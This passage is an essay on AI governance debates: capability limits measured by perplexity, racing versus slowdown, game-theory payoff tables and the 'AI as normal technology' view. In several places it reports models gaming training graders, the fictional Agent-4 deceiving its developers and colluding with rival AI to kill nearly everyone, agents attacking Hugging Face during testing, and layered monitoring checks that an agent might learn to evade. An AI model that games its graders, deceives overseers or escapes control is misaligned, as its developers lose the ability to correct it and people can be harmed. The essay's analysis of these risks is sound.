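A promise not to exceed some level of capability means little unless companies measure capability in the same way. OpenAI addressed this in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

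Their preferred measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had proposed eight days earlier. Developers train a language model in two main stages, pretraining and then reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, across a vast body of text. Perplexity measures how well pretraining went.

At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over a long text, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If a model always gives the correct word a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, as though it were guessing among ten equally likely words. A better model might have a perplexity of 5. Good prediction also allows a text to be stored in less space, since a word with a probability of one in eight takes three bits to encode and a word with a probability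 of one in four takes two. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that progress at this compression is the main reason AI's abilities have grown, and that other methods mostly harness the intelligence it produces.

Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanks the company for this and considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a member of METR who was unsure that perplexity was exactly right for pacing but thought it much better than counting computing power, because developers are getting more from the same amount of computation.

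Kaplan (2026) answered for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own loss curve in return and welcomed shared measures, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect anything a model gains in the second stage of training. According to his figures, reported by 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although GPT-4.5 was the weaker model.

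The other drawbacks concern how companies would react. A developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and so avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing. Or it could rely more on reinforcement learning, which the limit would not cover. Kaplan thinks that reinforcement learning may be more likely to cause misalignment, so a limit on loss alone could push developers towards the more dangerous method. Besides loss, he would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

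Kaplan's figures also show that a change of method can greatly increase ability while hardly changing loss, the proposed gauge. Anyone who relied on loss to keep the steps small would have missed the gain.

Perplexity has another weakness as a limit "relative to people". Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that even small language models beat people at next-token prediction. The human score therefore can't serve as a baseline for the limit, and somebody would have to decide what a given perplexity implies about a model's abilities compared with a person's.

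OpenAI's leaders say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they do not say where it should lie, who would check that companies obey, or what would happen to one that did not. OpenAI's leaders also think society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on a first proposal, since Pachocki's figures give other companies something definite to answer, and Kaplan answered within two weeks. But the proposed rule does not yet include a number, so no company could break it.

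### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but asked why anyone should trust the AI industry to restrain itself. Anthropic was leading the race, had been profitable for two quarters, and was about to sell shares to the public while advertising a possible market of $30 trillion. In a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) remarked that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the share sale, which has since gone ahead. Karpf also rejected the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, whereas evaluators invited by a company have no such power behind them.

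The November essay answers much of this criticism. Amodei's second principle would give testers the legal power to block a model. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also quotes him as saying that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas and that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued. A company trying to escape oversight would be unlikely to ask for these rules. Until Congress passes such a law, though, Karpf's objection still applies, and Anthropic can end its experiments whenever it likes.

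David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, made nearly the opposite complaint in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering. In regulatory capture, an industry gains control of its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit, for instance by supporting rules that large companies can afford to follow and new ones cannot. On his account, talk of danger helps the leading companies keep competitors out.

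Supporters of pacing reply that the rules would bind only the leaders. Lehane wants them to apply to a handful of well-resourced laboratories and to exempt start-ups and small developers. This answers the usual form of the charge, and slowing the leaders would give their followers a chance to catch up. But the rules could still protect the leaders in subtler ways. A newcomer that reached the frontier would face the full cost of compliance at once, and if all the leaders slowed by the same amount, whoever was ahead at the time would tend to stay there. These problems are a reason to have somebody other than the companies choose the measure and set the thresholds, but they do not show that the danger is invented.

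Amodei describes Anthropic's purpose as a "race to the top", in which he hopes the company will show that careful practices are possible and others will copy them. When a recruit joins because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually take an interest in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is drawing others into two races, one to good practice and one to superintelligence. He considers even the best current practice "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the gains in practice justify the race to superintelligence.

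### What the extra time would buy

Amodei's question about the pause of 2023 also applies to his own proposal. Anthropic has partly answered it, since its six-week delay is for security and alignment work. OpenAI's recent changes suggest other uses for the time. Lehane mentions stronger isolation for research systems, monitoring of everything a model does and of its written reasoning, and a compulsory alignment test before a model is used more widely inside the company. All of these are useful against known faults.

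Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, not just one or two. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks a sufficient slowdown probably requires an international agreement. He also finds the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI nebulous. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

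That last resort is close to what Amodei recommends from the start. The two disagree about whether to try a pause first because they disagree about how fast alignment research can go. Nobody has good evidence on that. Developers can count the faults they have found and repaired, but they do not know how many remain, so they cannot tell whether the work will take two more years or twenty.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, has been one of the most influential defenders of gradual learning. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), he argued that very powerful AI would come after AI that was only slightly less powerful, and that this gradual progress would be visible in economic growth. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, he agreed that developers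 must get alignment right on the first critical attempt but argued that they could learn from earlier experiments and failures.

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as *Forbes Australia* reported. This is partly consistent with his earlier view. He never thought that gradual progress made AI safe, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. Progress can also be very fast without sudden leaps. But the economic warning he once expected, a doubling of the world economy in four years, would not come in time. It would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, and the world economy has lately grown by about 3 per cent. Even if such a boom began tomorrow, the doubling would not be complete before the three years were over.

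Christiano worries that models are learning to game the grading used in their training. This is a problem for learning step by step, because developers also use scores to decide whether they have corrected a fault. A model that has learned to satisfy the grader could pass that check with the fault still in place, and its developers would go on to the next step mistakenly believing they had learned something from the last one.

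## The view that the right side must stay ahead

A joint slowdown works only if every developer near the frontier takes part, and many people doubt that they all will. They expect somebody to build AGI whatever any one company or government decides, so they care most about who does it. They would prefer a developer that answers to courts and voters, or at least one that takes the dangers seriously. They also think that only the front-runner has time for caution, because a developer that is behind falls further back whenever it stops for safety work.

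This argument is as old as OpenAI. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, later made public in a lawsuit between them, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

### A country in front, or a company

In the national version of this view, the right side is the United States, or the democracies together. The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, signed by David Sacks and two other officials. It recommended removing regulations that slow AI companies down, building data centres and power plants faster, and exporting American AI to allies. It also called for research on how to understand and control AI systems, but most of it is about speed. More recently, President Trump summarised the view as "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as quoted by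 Rendall and colleagues.

Sacks based his case on a long industrial contest rather than a sudden leap to AGI. He expected the country with the best chips, companies and customers to come out ahead. In August 2025 he wrote that predictions of a rapid take-off had been wrong and that the leading models were converging in performance. Katzke and Futerman point out in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a country can seek this kind of general technological advantage without trying to be first to superintelligence.

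Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the stronger claim in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay series that had many readers in Washington. He argued that superintelligence would give its owner a military advantage comparable only to nuclear weapons, and that the survival of the free world would depend on getting it first. Researchers call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate every other country. That October, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that a coalition of democracies gain the lead by "scaling quickly" and denying chips to its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to achieve military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, until its adversaries were better off joining than competing. *The Hopium Wars* quotes the plan at length.

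In the corporate version of this view, the right side is a careful company. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the company's existence as a calculated bet. Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. A company at the front can study the most capable models, and competitors and governments pay attention to how it behaves.

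The two versions can conflict. In the national version, any American winner will do, but a careful company has as much reason to fear a careless competitor in California as one in China. People also disagree about which company is careful. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over its direction, and Musk presented xAI as a safer choice than its rivals.

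### How a lead could buy safety

Staying ahead is a plan for safety only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right.

1. The leader builds faster than its rivals, restricts their supply of chips, and protects its own models from theft.
2. Shortly before its systems become dangerous, it stops making them more capable and moves its staff, its computers and the AI systems themselves to work on alignment.
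3. It moves on once it can control the next system, but before the closest rival catches up.
4. It uses its strength to negotiate an international safety regime, so that nobody else has a reason to race.

Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is a small example of the second step. The full plan would need much more time, and hurrying to gain that time brings the dangerous level closer. Suppose that at an unhurried pace the leader would reach that level in six years, with its rival six months behind. If both race, the leader gets there in four years and the rival in five. The lead has doubled to a year, but the leader arrives two years sooner. In this invented example, the plan makes sense only if six more months with a nearly dangerous system are worth more than two more years with weaker ones.

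Supporters can cite Amodei's and OpenAI's argument that researchers learn more from stronger systems and can use them to do some of the research. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply that racing also gives researchers less time with each earlier system. They add that some of the necessary work is political, and legislatures and diplomats don't work faster just because AI research speeds up.

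The leader also has to keep its lead until it needs it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies generally reach level two or three on a five-level security scale, and that stopping a determined government takes level four or five. A rival that steals the finished model can erase most of a lead almost immediately. Even without theft, leads can shrink quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months.

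Finally, the leader has to be able to stop. Abiri describes politicians and companies using the race to argue against safety rules, as when Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the industry. This argument undermines the plan, because a government that gives up its power to hold companies back may win a lead but can then only hope that the leading company chooses to stop.

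Rendall and colleagues find two other gaps in Aschenbrenner's version. He seems to assume that China would not start a war to prevent the United States from reaching superintelligence first. He also worries that a foreign dictator could use superintelligence to rule forever, but an American monopoly could give someone in the United States the same opportunity.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario, is the best-known account of a leader deciding whether to use up its lead. It follows an American company, OpenBrain, month by month. The other American companies are three to nine months behind, and the leading Chinese one, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026. OpenBrain uses each model to speed up research on the next. China then steals one of the models, and by the autumn of 2027 DeepCent is only two months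 behind.

At that point OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, has been deceiving them. The evidence is worrying but inconclusive. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4 after some superficial repairs. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, the American and Chinese AI systems make a deal with each other, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, catches it lying and shuts it down. The US government transfers most of the computing power of OpenBrain's American competitors to OpenBrain, which keeps it ahead of China while it goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. From there, OpenBrain develops a superintelligence that obeys the committee.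 Humanity survives, but a handful of people have gained enormous power. Rodriguez and Cox sum up the two outcomes as extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

The slowdown ending presents Aschenbrenner's second and third steps as a story, not as evidence that they would work. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending by repeatedly asking what would happen next, with no particular result in mind. They wrote the slowdown ending to reach a good outcome, and a note to *AI 2027* says that this made it harder to write. The story is more useful as a list of what the leading developer would need. OpenBrain's committee acts before it has proof, and the government can take computing power from other companies within weeks. Without that extra computing power, a two-month lead might not have been enough.

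The AI Futures Project has since revised both its dates and its advice. In November 2025 it added a note to *AI 2027* clarifying that 2027 had been its most likely year for AGI when it published the scenario. The authors' median estimates, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive, had ranged from 2028 to 2035. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction. *AI 2027* is the most famous story about using a lead, but the new scenario recommends an agreement that would make a lead less important. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), companies in several countries would develop it slowly under a "verified slowdown" and be open about everything except the numerical settings of their models.

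### The payoff tables

Supporters of racing often say that the situation leaves them no choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum test this with game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one country, and only the order of the numbers matters. The table below shows how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum adjust the payoffs to one country, called "you", in three stages.

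| Assumption | Both hold back | Only you race | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racers' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A mutual race is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Winning brings less power | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings more benefits | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The top row is the prisoner's dilemma. Racing gives you 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. Racing is better either way, so both countries race and get 2, though each could have had 3 if both had held back.

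Adding the dangers of a mutual race, such as loss of control and nuclear war, lowers the last number from 2 to 1. This makes the race worse for everybody but gives no one a reason to leave it, because 1 is still better than 0.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question how much a country would gain by winning the race. A slight lead may not be enough to dominate a nuclear power, and a rival that saw itself losing could steal the model or attack the data centres. They therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They write that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is correct in the strict sense, because racing and holding back are now equally good against a rival that holds back. But racing is still better against a rival that races, so a country unsure of its rival would still race.

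Only the last change makes restraint the better choice when the rival also holds back. Two countries that hold back together could share safety research, agree on tests and check each other's compliance, so the payoff for mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5. Racing is still the better choice if the rival races. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side will hold back if it is confident that the other will.

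The result therefore depends on how much cooperation is worth, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that judging how likely cooperation is falls outside the scope of their paper. Someone who thinks an agreement with China would be worthless can accept everything else they say and stay in the third row.

Katzke and Futerman also arrive at a trust dilemma, but they start from the racers' own belief that superintelligence could defeat any army on Earth. They argue that this power would make superintelligence more dangerous to pursue as well as more valuable. If it escaped control, it could defeat the army of the country that built it. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A rival that understood this would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. Secrecy would not help much, because a leak would let the rival keep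 up, and without one the rival would have more reason to use force.

### When an uncontrolled AGI is a loss for both sides

In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival. Including that possibility can change the ranking much more than their adjustments do.

In *The Hopium Wars*, Max Tegmark argues that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so whoever builds it first will lose control of it. He calls the contest a suicide race rather than an arms race because no side can win it. On this view, a country gains nothing by racing, even if it is certain that its rival will.

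Most governments would put the risk of losing control between zero and certainty. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this case. (Dung is a co-author, and two other co-authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.) A safe win is worth 1 to a country, and a safe win by a hostile rival is worth 0. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries get −*C*. A country that races has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. A country that holds back has no such risk but is slower.

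Suppose the countries are evenly matched, so each has a 50 per cent chance of winning if both hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.5. With the settings Roussel and colleagues use for well-informed enemies, racing against a rival that holds back raises a country's chance to 82 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is 0.57 if *C* is 1, so racing is better, and 0.45 if *C* is 2, so holding back is better. The two choices are equal when *C* is about 1.6.

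A country has much less reason to hold back if its rival races. By the same formulas, it should then hold back only if *C* is above about 8.9. Below 1.6 both countries race, and above 8.9 both hold back, whatever the other does. Between those values, each country wants to match the other, which is the trust dilemma again.

*C* measures how much worse it is to lose control than to lose to the rival, in units of how much better it is to win than to lose to the rival. People have disagreed about comparisons like this before. According to a source quoted by Rendall and colleagues, some people in the Cold War said "Better dead than Red", which would make *C* zero or less. When scientists feared that the first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite position, which would make *C* very large. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be better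 "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

The model also supports one part of the racers' case, that a leader can be more cautious than a follower. If one country has a 90 per cent chance of winning an even contest, it will hold back once *C* is above about 1, even if its rival is racing. But its caution does not make the follower careful, and the follower will keep racing until *C* reaches about 3.7. Between those two values, only the leader holds back, and its chance of winning falls from 90 per cent to 67 per cent.

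One simplification in this model favours restraint, because a country that "pauses" can still win, and with no risk. Pausing is therefore more like slow, perfectly safe development than a halt. A country that really stopped would have no chance of winning during the pause, so it would need a stronger reason to stop.

### Whether racing makes the rival race

Katzke and Futerman give an example that seems to favour racing. The United States is about to build superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it does not build, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will build, because building carries the smaller risk.

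The 20 per cent, however, depends partly on what the United States does. If holding back under a verified agreement reduced it to 5 per cent, a self-interested government would hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing raises the figure by persuading the rival that it must race to avoid being dominated, so believing there is a race could create one.

They argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI had begun. Governments were spending fairly little on frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many of the best models were free to download. Rendall and colleagues, who also doubt that China is racing, pointed out in October 2026 that AI development still lacked the secrecy of the nuclear arms race and that Washington had repeatedly loosened its restrictions on advanced chip sales. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China's leader starts to nationalise AI research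 in mid-2026. The absence of public signs of a race is weak evidence about a government's private plans, but it counts against the claim that the race is already unstoppable.

Supporters of racing can answer that the rival may not share the fear. Roussel and colleagues give both countries the same *C*, but a government that thinks loss of control is a fantasy, or that its own engineers can prevent it, will race at levels of danger that would deter the other. Neither government can see the other's estimate. Either could also promise restraint and continue in secret, so a country that holds back on trust alone depends on the other's honesty for its security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say whether a country should race against a rival that will race no matter what. They consider that case unrealistic, because pressure or an agreement could change the rival's mind.

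This answer is a good reason to insist on verification before relying on a rival's promise, but it does not show that racing is safe. The argument for racing also requires that the winner be able to control what it builds. Whether the winner is a democracy or a dictatorship, or a careful company or a careless one, matters only if somebody can direct the system. If a few months of concentrated work on control just before systems become dangerous would be enough, a country with a lead of that length has a strong case for keeping it and then using it for that work. If the work would take many years, as Eli Lifland believes, no developer has a long enough lead, and staying ahead mostly means being the first to lose control.

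## The view that there will be no single moment of emergence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. Unlike people who want a halt, a joint slowdown or a safe lead, they do not expect some system to become so capable that controlling it is a new kind of problem.

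They still consider AI a major invention. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference talk in Seoul, Narayanan compared it to the industrial revolution and added, "We're not AI skeptics." But they see no threshold after which its effects suddenly arrive. In *AGI is not a milestone*, a follow-up essay from May 2025, they ask why it would not be obvious when somebody had built AGI if it is so momentous. They think that if a company announced an AGI tomorrow, nobody would need to do anything differently.

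Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not by itself refute their view. It is easy to confuse their view with the belief that AI is about to stop improving. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025, they warned in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that anyone it had converted to their view might have misunderstood it. The computer scientist Cal Newport is closer to believing that progress will soon stop. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence and that larger language models won't be nearly enough.

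### Between an invention and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages of technical change. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. Adoption occurs when a person or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, which may require new laws and new ways of organising work. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention but leave the later stages almost as slow as before.

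For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged whole buildings around production lines, and then they had to hire and train people differently.

High-stakes uses take longer still. The hospital software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which point a warning was of little use. Because a crash does much more harm than a lost game, self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, whereas the program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan, the AI forecaster Ajeya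 Cotra describes two causes of delay: developers have to wait for real-world failures to learn from, and people may not want to be test subjects.

Slow diffusion gives regulators and customers time to notice a fault before much depends on the system. It also makes the threshold for AGI shift under definitions based on economic value, like OpenAI's. Once machines can do a task cheaply, the task loses much of its economic value, and people move to tasks that machines can't yet do.

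### Capability and power

Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently capable system would be able to take control whatever people did, so they worry mainly about what it would want. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that capability is different from power, which is the ability to change the world around you. A program might be able to run a power station better than the staff, but it has no power over the station until somebody connects it to the controls. They would let capability grow and restrict the power any one system gets.

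They also doubt that AI will be much more capable than people using AI. Chess is an exception, since a human player paired with a chess program can hardly do better than play the program's moves, but they think few important tasks are like this. Where a job needs superhuman speed, as in parts of running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate that part and people stay in control of the whole system.

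The checks they recommend mostly come from ordinary engineering and computer security. A company that uses an AI agent for bookkeeping, for example, can let it prepare payments but not send large ones, and can make its actions reversible. A simpler program can monitor the agent for odd behaviour, the bank can delay unusual transfers, and an auditor can compare the accounts with the invoices. If three independent checks each miss one bad payment in five, together they miss 0.8 per cent of bad payments (0.2³). The real figure would be higher if the agent learned how the checks worked, or if the same model ran several of them.

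Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action an AI takes. They expect that the person would start to approve actions without checking them, or that the company would lose business to a less careful competitor.

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to misaligned aims. If a robot sent to fetch paper clips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the clips, its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to the fear of a machine that takes its instructions too literally, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky's fear of a machine that understands its instructions, has other goals and waits to pursue them. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can look inside a model and use other AI systems to catch it lying. That may be enough,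 but only if detection improves at least as fast as the ability to deceive.

### Resilience instead of a few guarded models

If the main defences are outside the AI system, who owns the system matters less. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore oppose nonproliferation, the policy of limiting who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on freely downloadable models. They prefer resilience, which means preparing a society to absorb harm and recover quickly.

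Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks somebody into giving up a password. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the customer is a marketer or a thief. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work without that information. Similarly, they favor having suppliers of dangerous biological materials screen customers over trying to remove all knowledge of biology from models.

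*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) compares AI with nuclear weapons. Preventing the spread of those weapons has taken an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it has worked as well as it has because enriched uranium is hard to do without. Kapoor and Narayanan see no such physical bottleneck for AI, and they think a rival state can match the best models within months. They seem to dismiss the possibility of a bottleneck too quickly, since few companies can make the most advanced chips. But their other objection holds even if chips are a bottleneck. A government that relies on a few companies to guard a dangerous capability loses its protection when somebody steals one model. And if everyone uses the same few models, one flaw exposes them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

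Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, supports resilience but does not share their expectation of slow change. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she largely accepts that AI may advance quickly and give many people the means to cause mass deaths, but thinks a serious attempt to restrict it would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts the argument about economics but not the one about safety. He thinks AI justifies extraordinary government action because its new abilities surprise even its developers. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slow adoption gives no protection against criminals, who can use a new model without reorganising a company first. Protection then depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan have usually expected that it would, because defenders can search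 their own software for flaws and repair them before anyone else finds them. By September 2026 they thought it plausible that more capable agents would weaken this advantage.

Most of the resilience measures that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor propose in "AI as Normal Technology", such as early-warning systems, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reporting, would be useful however AI develops. But they also want more competition and more open models, and they admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, which is difficult with open models because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. They also complain that governments have been reluctant to fund resilience, so the strategy currently relies on defences that nobody has built.

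### Why rivals worry them less

Narayanan and Kapoor regard races to cut corners on safety as an old problem that can be solved. Such races occurred among garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early airlines. Companies neglected safety while other people suffered the consequences of accidents, and the races ended once regulation made the companies bear those consequences.

Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars show that competition can reward careful companies. Waymo introduced its cars cautiously and became the leader. Its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and then closed, and Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. They also cite social media as a case that went badly. Companies competed to make their feeds more absorbing, and regulators were slow to respond, partly because social harms are much harder to trace to a feed than crashes are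 to a car.

For competition between countries, they compare AI with nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. A country that runs unsafe reactors suffers most of the damage itself, so countries never raced to build the least safe ones. Their comparison excludes military AI and cyberattacks on other countries. These are large omissions, because people who want the United States to stay ahead are thinking mostly about military power.

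The comparison with cars works best for products that customers use in public. Regulators could see Cruise's accidents and take away its licence. An accident inside an AI company may stay secret. Amodei has proposed a law that would let testers block a training run, but it is not yet in force. It would apply Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy for races at an earlier stage than they had in mind.

### What they changed after the incidents of 2026

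Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that AI's benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". But the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how unevenly AI would improve, and so how soon it would become good at breaking into computers.

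Kapoor and Narayanan still regard the incidents as mainly security failures, and say that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They expect an extra dollar to do more good spent on controlling agents than on improving the agents' aims. But they think control methods will keep up with more capable agents only if companies invest in them and reorganise so that staff use them. They also want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) go further in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, arguing that calling an agent "rogue" diverts investigators from the decisions of the company that ran it.

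The incidents also gave some support to their "continuity hypothesis" that dangerous behaviour will become visible while it is still fairly harmless, which is close to Barak's expectation of early warnings. The agents of 2026 fitted the hypothesis because they were bad at covering their tracks.

The concession about criminals also applies to runaway agents. An agent that breaks out of a test doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt it, so slow adoption offers little protection. The case for safety then depends on how good the checks are, and the companies involved in 2026 had not applied the checks they knew about.

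### Slow in the economy, fast in the laboratories

The economic forecast has held up well. Four years after the release of ChatGPT, about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Its use at work is rising gradually. Adoption is also uneven, with the share above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms.

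Counting users exaggerates the effect of generative AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor warned. One survey found that 40 per cent of American adults used it in August 2024, but that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. If 40 per cent of workers each use it for two hours of a 40-hour week, it accounts for 2 per cent of all working hours.

Weak models no longer explain slow adoption. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and colleagues criticised the report's lack of detail but counted it as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks without getting stuck. The gap between what AI can do and what most firms do with it has widened, as their theory predicts.

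AI companies, however, face few of the delays in that theory. They are the first users of the technology they invent, and they don't need a regulator's approval to use a new model in their own research or have to explain their business to an outside supplier. A model can therefore help build its successor before the other three quarters of American businesses adopt AI. By Anthropic's own estimate, the share of its research and development work that Claude led rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent between February and August 2026.

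Narayanan answered this objection in September 2026, in a note on Anthropic's figures. He argued that handing tasks to AI is several steps short of faster progress, and further still from an intelligence explosion. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, they release software only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much their users have gained. Narayanan expects AI research to follow the same pattern, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work in between. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people regular chances to see what the systems are doing.

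Software is a reasonable precedent, but the companies have a strong incentive to remove this bottleneck. Even a moderate speedup would also matter more in AI research than elsewhere, because each improved model can help build the next. Narayanan partly accepts the point. He says the balance could break if recursive self-improvement no longer involved people, and he thinks regulators should focus on preventing that rather than on limiting computing power.

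### What would prove them wrong

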